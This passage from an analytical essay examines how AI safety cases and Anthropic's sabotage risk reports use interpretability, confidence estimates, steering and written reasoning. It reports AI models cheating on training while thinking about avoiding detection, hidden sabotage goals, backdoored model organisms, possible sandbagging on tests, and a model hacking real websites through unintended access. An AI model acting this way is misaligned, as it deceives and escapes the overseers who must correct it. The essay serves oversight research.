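The rate stated in a claim is different from the confidence people should have in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day and also know that 1 in 20 such forecasts turns out wrong. The safety team likewise has to say how confident it is that the rate of unrequested edits is below 1 in 100,000.

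They calculated confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. They used two methods. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇.

The more cautious method adds up the doubts:

P ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

With 95% confidence in each of seven components, the first method gives about 70% confidence in the whole and the second gives 65%. By either method, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each component. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

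The coding agent's entry has the same problem. Its bounds on vague tickets and quoted requests each have 95% confidence, so adding the two 5% doubts leaves 90% confidence that both hold. That figure doesn't account for any doubt about the word "only".

Besides weakening its claim, a team can support it with two arguments. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But if both rely on the same feature label, and that label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the team can't be more than 95% confident that at least one argument holds, even if the rest of each argument is sound.

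The numbers in these calculations are also hard to justify. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. They found it difficult to quantify confidence credibly, though the attempt can improve a safety case. Others can repeat this procedure, unlike one engineer's hunch, but models trained on similar text may repeatedly make the same mistake. For now, the numbers seem more useful for finding the component whose failure would do the most damage than for certifying that a system is safe.

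### When a coherent case hides a false premise

Suppose the feature labelled "permission request" actually responds to the security team's name. Because that team files nearly all the requests, the logs would still fit the surrogate, a probe trained on them would match the feature, and a circuit traced on the same tickets would seem to connect requests with edits. These results all depend on the same correlation, so they don't independently support the label.

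Elgin thinks inventing a coherent false account is harder than philosophers suppose, because the inventor has to ignore so much of what they would normally consider. An organization may find it easier than a single person does. One group chooses the test tickets, another summarizes the doubts, and the manager at the end sees only the agreement. Barrett and colleagues call coherence pathological when people achieve it by leaving out awkward facts. They suggest checking whether a case holds together only because its authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The coding agent's entry excludes quoted text, which is legitimate because software removes that text before the agent reads the ticket. If the team had only declared quoted requests out of scope, the agent would still make the unwanted edits.

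Safety engineers have long known this danger. Feakins and colleagues call cases "paper safety" when they only confirm what a company had already decided. Barrett and colleagues found no pathological coherence in RobotCorp's case, but this is weak evidence of its absence, because the people who looked for it had also built the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws. Bloomfield suggests testing whether reviewers notice the flaws in plausible arguments written by AI, and making the reviewers defend a case without AI assistance.

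A coding agent could also influence the evidence about itself, for example by writing the tests that its code must pass. RobotCorp's case would therefore give no weight to anything the agent writes unless somebody verifies it independently. The company's safety team should treat the agent's explanations of its own edits the same way.

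## How published safety arguments have used interpretability

Anthropic published a hypothetical safety argument in 2024 and has published safety arguments about its own models since October 2025. The hypothetical argument relied mostly on interpretability, but the later ones rely on it much less. How Anthropic weighs interpretability against other evidence in the later arguments shows how faithful it thinks its interpretability explanations are.

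### An argument that rests on features

Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, considered how Anthropic might one day argue that a model capable of causing a catastrophe was still safe to use. The main danger he had in mind was sabotage, in which the model deliberately undermines the company's tests or oversight. One of his sketches relies on interpretability and works roughly as follows:

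1. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan.
2. They train some models to misbehave on purpose, which they call model organisms, and check that switching off a feature stops the misbehaviour.
3. They watch these features whenever anyone uses the real model.
4. If the features become active more than a handful of times, the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

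The company could then claim that the model can't commit sabotage without activating one of these features and triggering a detailed review. This claim of absence requires that the network represent harmful intentions as features and that the autoencoder find them. Smith's point that a system can have goals it never stores anywhere counts against the first assumption, and Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders recovered known features poorly counts against the second.

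The causal check needs an even stronger assumption, that every dangerous model depends on the same feature to misbehave, including models that became dangerous in ways nobody planned. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving, that shows only that this one model depended on the feature. Researchers may find one cause and miss another, as with the coding agent's two paths to an unwanted edit. Monitoring the features while the model is in use also assumes that they keep their meaning on new kinds of input. The rule for withdrawing the model works only if the features stay inactive during harmless tasks, such as writing a thriller about a saboteur.

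An instrumentalist who judged the alarm by its record instead of relying on these assumptions would have only results from model organisms, because nobody has a collection of models that learned to scheme by accident. To apply that record to a real schemer, researchers would have to argue that both kinds of model misbehave through the same internal steps.

Readers soon found problems with the sketch. One asked how researchers would find the features at all. A feature of high concern should almost never be active in ordinary use, since the company would otherwise withdraw the model. But autoencoders need examples to learn a feature, and people need examples to label it. If a feature is active once in ten billion words and the autoencoder trains on one billion, the chance that the training text contains an example is about 10%.

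Researchers could look for examples elsewhere by studying the model as it was before its safety training, feeding it transcripts of harmful behaviour, or instructing or steering it to misbehave. Each method assumes that the features researchers find will also be active when the finished model misbehaves unprompted. Grosse acknowledged that reliable features of high concern would be difficult to identify. A single feature might not be enough, so researchers might need a rule such as "the feature for a harmful plan is active and the features for fiction are not".

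Another reader objected that an unknown combination of features, or a mechanism that isn't a feature at all, might also produce sabotage. Switching off known features in model organisms gives some evidence against this but can't rule it out. A more hopeful reader replied that the argument would be quite valuable if researchers found a feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in every one of a varied and realistic set of model organisms, without tuning their search to those cases. That reader estimated that such a feature would have more than an 80% chance of catching any particular attempt, but doubted that anyone would find one. Catching 80% of attempts would cut the risk to a fifth of what it was, which is a large improvement but falls far short of showing that the model *can't* commit sabotage unnoticed.

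Grosse didn't think any of his sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described more modest roles for interpretability. Researchers could use it only to detect misalignment (aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended), and establish how accurate it is from other evidence or by having a team try to defeat it. Or they could use it to remove misalignment. Anthropic's later reports use it mainly for detection.

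### Why three pillars could not stand apart

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the company's first full argument about a real model, Claude Opus 4. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes how much risk they think there is, while a safety case would have to show that the risk is below a level set in advance.

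The report claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide what it has done on complex tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The third claim is that something is absent from the model's internals, yet Anthropic (2025) did not use interpretability "in any significant way" to support it. The evidence came from more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of people testing the model in conversation. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would later give firmer assurance that models were not deliberately undermining its tests.

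Anthropic had originally planned a different kind of argument. Bowman's November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described three largely independent pillars, each an argument for safety by itself. One would show that the model lacks the ability to commit catastrophic sabotage. Another would use alignment tests, perhaps with interpretability, to show that it does not intend to. Bowman had come to think that this plan was not very workable at present.

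In the pilot report, the evidence about the model's goals depends on the evidence about its abilities, which is one reason the pillars are hard to separate. A model with dangerous goals could pass the behavioural tests by recognizing them and behaving well. Anthropic thought this unlikely because Opus 4 is bad at hiding what it has done and would have to recognize hundreds of test scenarios without ever giving itself away.

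If three independent pillars each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 1,000. If the evidence about goals is worthless whenever the evidence about abilities is wrong, the chance rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. This shared weakness also gets worse as models become more capable, because the tests of goals work only if the model is bad at deception.

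Interpretability could make the pillars more independent, since a method that read a model's goals directly from its activations would not depend on the model being bad at hiding them. The method's explanatory faithfulness matters a great deal here, because a surrogate that only matches the model's behaviour will also match its good behaviour during tests, and so could miss hidden goals.

### Looking for hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6

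Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was the first of these reports to include an interpretability investigation of the model in question. It has four general claims:

- Models that Anthropic trains by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
- The company's tests and investigations found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
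- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- It has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out long, complex plans.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the report, describes these as general claims that count as evidence against all kinds of sabotage. A serious mistake in one of them would therefore weaken the argument about many kinds of sabotage. METR had also reviewed the pilot report. Both METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers agreed with its assessment of the overall risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

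Interpretability supports the middle two claims, that Anthropic found no dangerous goals and that the model could not have hidden them. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of situation. It does not think they would probably have caught misbehaviour that depends on a context they didn't study. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, and interpretability doesn't remove it because researchers still have to choose which inputs to look at.

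Anthropic also says that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by studying the model in isolation. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. Anthropic instead combines evidence about training, earlier models, abilities and behaviour. It concludes with "high but not perfect confidence" that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, and is less confident about misbehaviour in unusual contexts.

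The weight of this evidence depends on the kind of sabotage. Anthropic considers eight ways the model could contribute to a later catastrophe. For three of them, which would require the model to misbehave fairly often, such as by repeatedly doing poor work on safety research, it counts the model's lack of dangerous tendencies as a strong reason for low concern. For the other five, including several that would take only a few well-chosen actions, it counts this as a moderate reason. This seems right, since testers and interpretability researchers have more chances to find a goal that often affects the model's behavior.

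The strength of the claim also depends on how well the methods find goals that exist. Anthropic tested its auditing methods on model organisms. An automated auditor that studied behaviour identified the problem in 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. In another exercise, it rated all four models that researchers had trained to be misaligned as worse than their normal counterparts. Four is a small sample, and a method with a catch rate of only 47% would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Most of these model organisms were also weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says that the strongest models are the most likely to evade detection.

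### When behavioural tests depend on steering

Interpretability has a less visible but possibly more important role in Anthropic's behavioural tests. A model can behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore ran most of the tests its argument relies on both normally and while steering the model away from internal signals associated with being tested. Similar behaviour in both runs would suggest that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognizing the test.

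Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that steering made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic treats this as some evidence against the model having concealed worse behaviour because it suspected a test.

Researchers can be more confident in a result when steering increases misbehaviour than when it has little effect. An increase, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reveals something that the ordinary test missed and that researchers can investigate further. When steering has little effect, the model's suspicions may make little difference to its behaviour, or the steering may have removed only part of them. The second explanation is a serious possibility because networks often have backup paths. To rule it out, researchers need to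 know that the directions they suppress cover nearly everything the model uses to recognize a test.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose this kind of concealment. It also did not use steering in its most realistic tests, where the auditor gave Mythos Preview real tools and sometimes copies of the company's code. It relies mainly on records of real work inside the company, which can't have this problem because they are not tests. The remaining worry is extreme or unusual situations that seldom come up in ordinary work, for which the company still depends on tests and steering.

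In one of Anthropic's own exercises, researchers trained a model organism to put flaws into code only under particular conditions, and the alignment audit did not detect this behaviour. Anthropic regards the result as consistent with its claims, since it had never claimed that the audit could find behaviour that doesn't occur in the audit or in current use. That is fair, but it also means that Anthropic would need new support for a claim that a fault is absent whenever it changed how it uses the model.

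Interpretability did better at showing that something was present. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". They also estimated which features affected the model's output. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a case in which Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, and descriptions of its activations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Such descriptions can be false, but the researchers had an independent reason to take this one seriously because they already knew the model had cheated.

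Anthropic gave interpretability little weight in April. Its arguments relied mainly on experience with recent models and on those models' weakness at covert action. It then wrote that it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on them. It concluded that the risk was very low but higher than for previous models.

### Written reasoning as a surrogate

The reasoning a model writes before answering is also a surrogate, since people read it to learn how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's reports are unusually precise about how faithful this reasoning must be.

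Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Models often leave out things that influenced them. For Opus 4.6, it therefore relies on a weaker claim, that the model doesn't do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a subject its written reasoning never mentions. If so, the text can omit the real reason for a decision and still be good evidence that the model has not worked out a complicated plan. The weaker claim is about mechanism, because it requires long chains of thought to pass through the text.

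Anthropic tested part of this claim by replacing the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well. If it had been hiding information in its exact wording, the paraphrase should have removed that information and hurt its performance. The claim is less secure in another respect, because the model can evidently do some useful computation that has nothing to do with the text. It did slightly better when researchers gave it meaningless filler, such as a sequence of numbers, in place of its own reasoning. Anthropic considers this computation much weaker than ordinary reasoning because the steps can't build on one another in the same way.

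The argument also assumed that training had not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. In February, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage this. In April, it disclosed that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made, and it may have made little. But it undermined a premise of the February report, and readers of that report could not have found it.

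During the pilot, METR's questions about pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning had similarly revealed miscommunication on the subject within Anthropic, and the company changed some of its practices. Outside reviewers can therefore improve this kind of evidence by asking developers how they trained the network, without examining the network at all.

Other developers' arguments also rely more on written reasoning than on features or circuits. This is clearest at OpenAI, whose safety cases depend on being able to monitor that reasoning. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case instead argued that its model was unable to scheme. This argument didn't depend on what the model's goals were, so the company didn't have to show that a list of features was complete. But such an argument stops working once models gain the abilities needed to scheme. Developers will then have to rely more on evidence about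 what their models are trying to do, which is harder to get from behaviour alone.

### A definition that needs perfect interpretability

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, "Model 2". The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model". A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model. Under this definition, understanding the computation might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet, and people might be unable to observe a misaligned computation.

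This definition is realist because it makes misalignment depend on what happens inside the model, even if the model behaves perfectly and no existing method could reveal the problem. The April report had already taken a similar view. It suggested measuring how consistently a model is misaligned by the share of possible inputs that would produce misaligned computations, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability.

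The August report then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists (K), unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive (P), and unknown misalignment that is severe but depends on the context (C). For each part, it multiplies the probability *p* that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm *h* if it does, and the fraction *u* of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

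R = p_K h_K u_K + p_P h_P u_P + p_C h_C u_C.

Interpretability could help most with p_P and p_C, the probabilities of undetected misalignment. Anthropic argues that p_P is very low and, less confidently, that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) says the most important support for both claims is the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If models can't conceal misalignment, the lack of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

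As in the pilot, several arguments therefore rest on one premise, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail without it. The evidence for the premise comes largely from tests in which models did badly at covert tasks. A model that recognized those tests might do badly on purpose, though thezvi thinks evidence from natural language autoencoders gives some reassurance about this. Interpretability again has a supporting role, but here it supports the premise on which the other claims depend.

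Thezvi's main doubt is whether Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after a similar problem at OpenAI. This weakens the argument that nothing is wrong because nothing has been reported, since people can miss even behaviour that nobody is trying to hide. It doesn't show that the models were concealing anything.

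### The standard in practice

The reports use a realist definition of misalignment but a mostly instrumentalist standard of evidence. None requires a surrogate to match the target model's computation at every step. Anthropic judges its auditing methods mainly by whether they find faults researchers planted, and it uses interpretability findings alongside other evidence.

When its researchers use interpretability and find signs that something is present, Anthropic accepts a rough explanation and looks for confirmation elsewhere. When they find nothing, the company counts this as modest evidence about the kinds of situation they studied. The performance of current methods roughly justifies this approach. But outsiders can't check a judgement of "likely, though not certain". It would mean more if Anthropic published how often its interpretability researchers, working without behavioural tests,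 find planted goals in a model as capable as the one they are assessing.

Two arguments in the reports depend on greater faithfulness, though the reports don't formally require it. The argument from written reasoning holds only if complex planning goes through the text, which Anthropic has tested by changing the text. The argument from steering depends on the suppressed directions containing most of what the model uses to recognize a test. Anthropic has less evidence for this. If it is false, the model could still recognize tests and behave well in them while the results looked just as reassuring.
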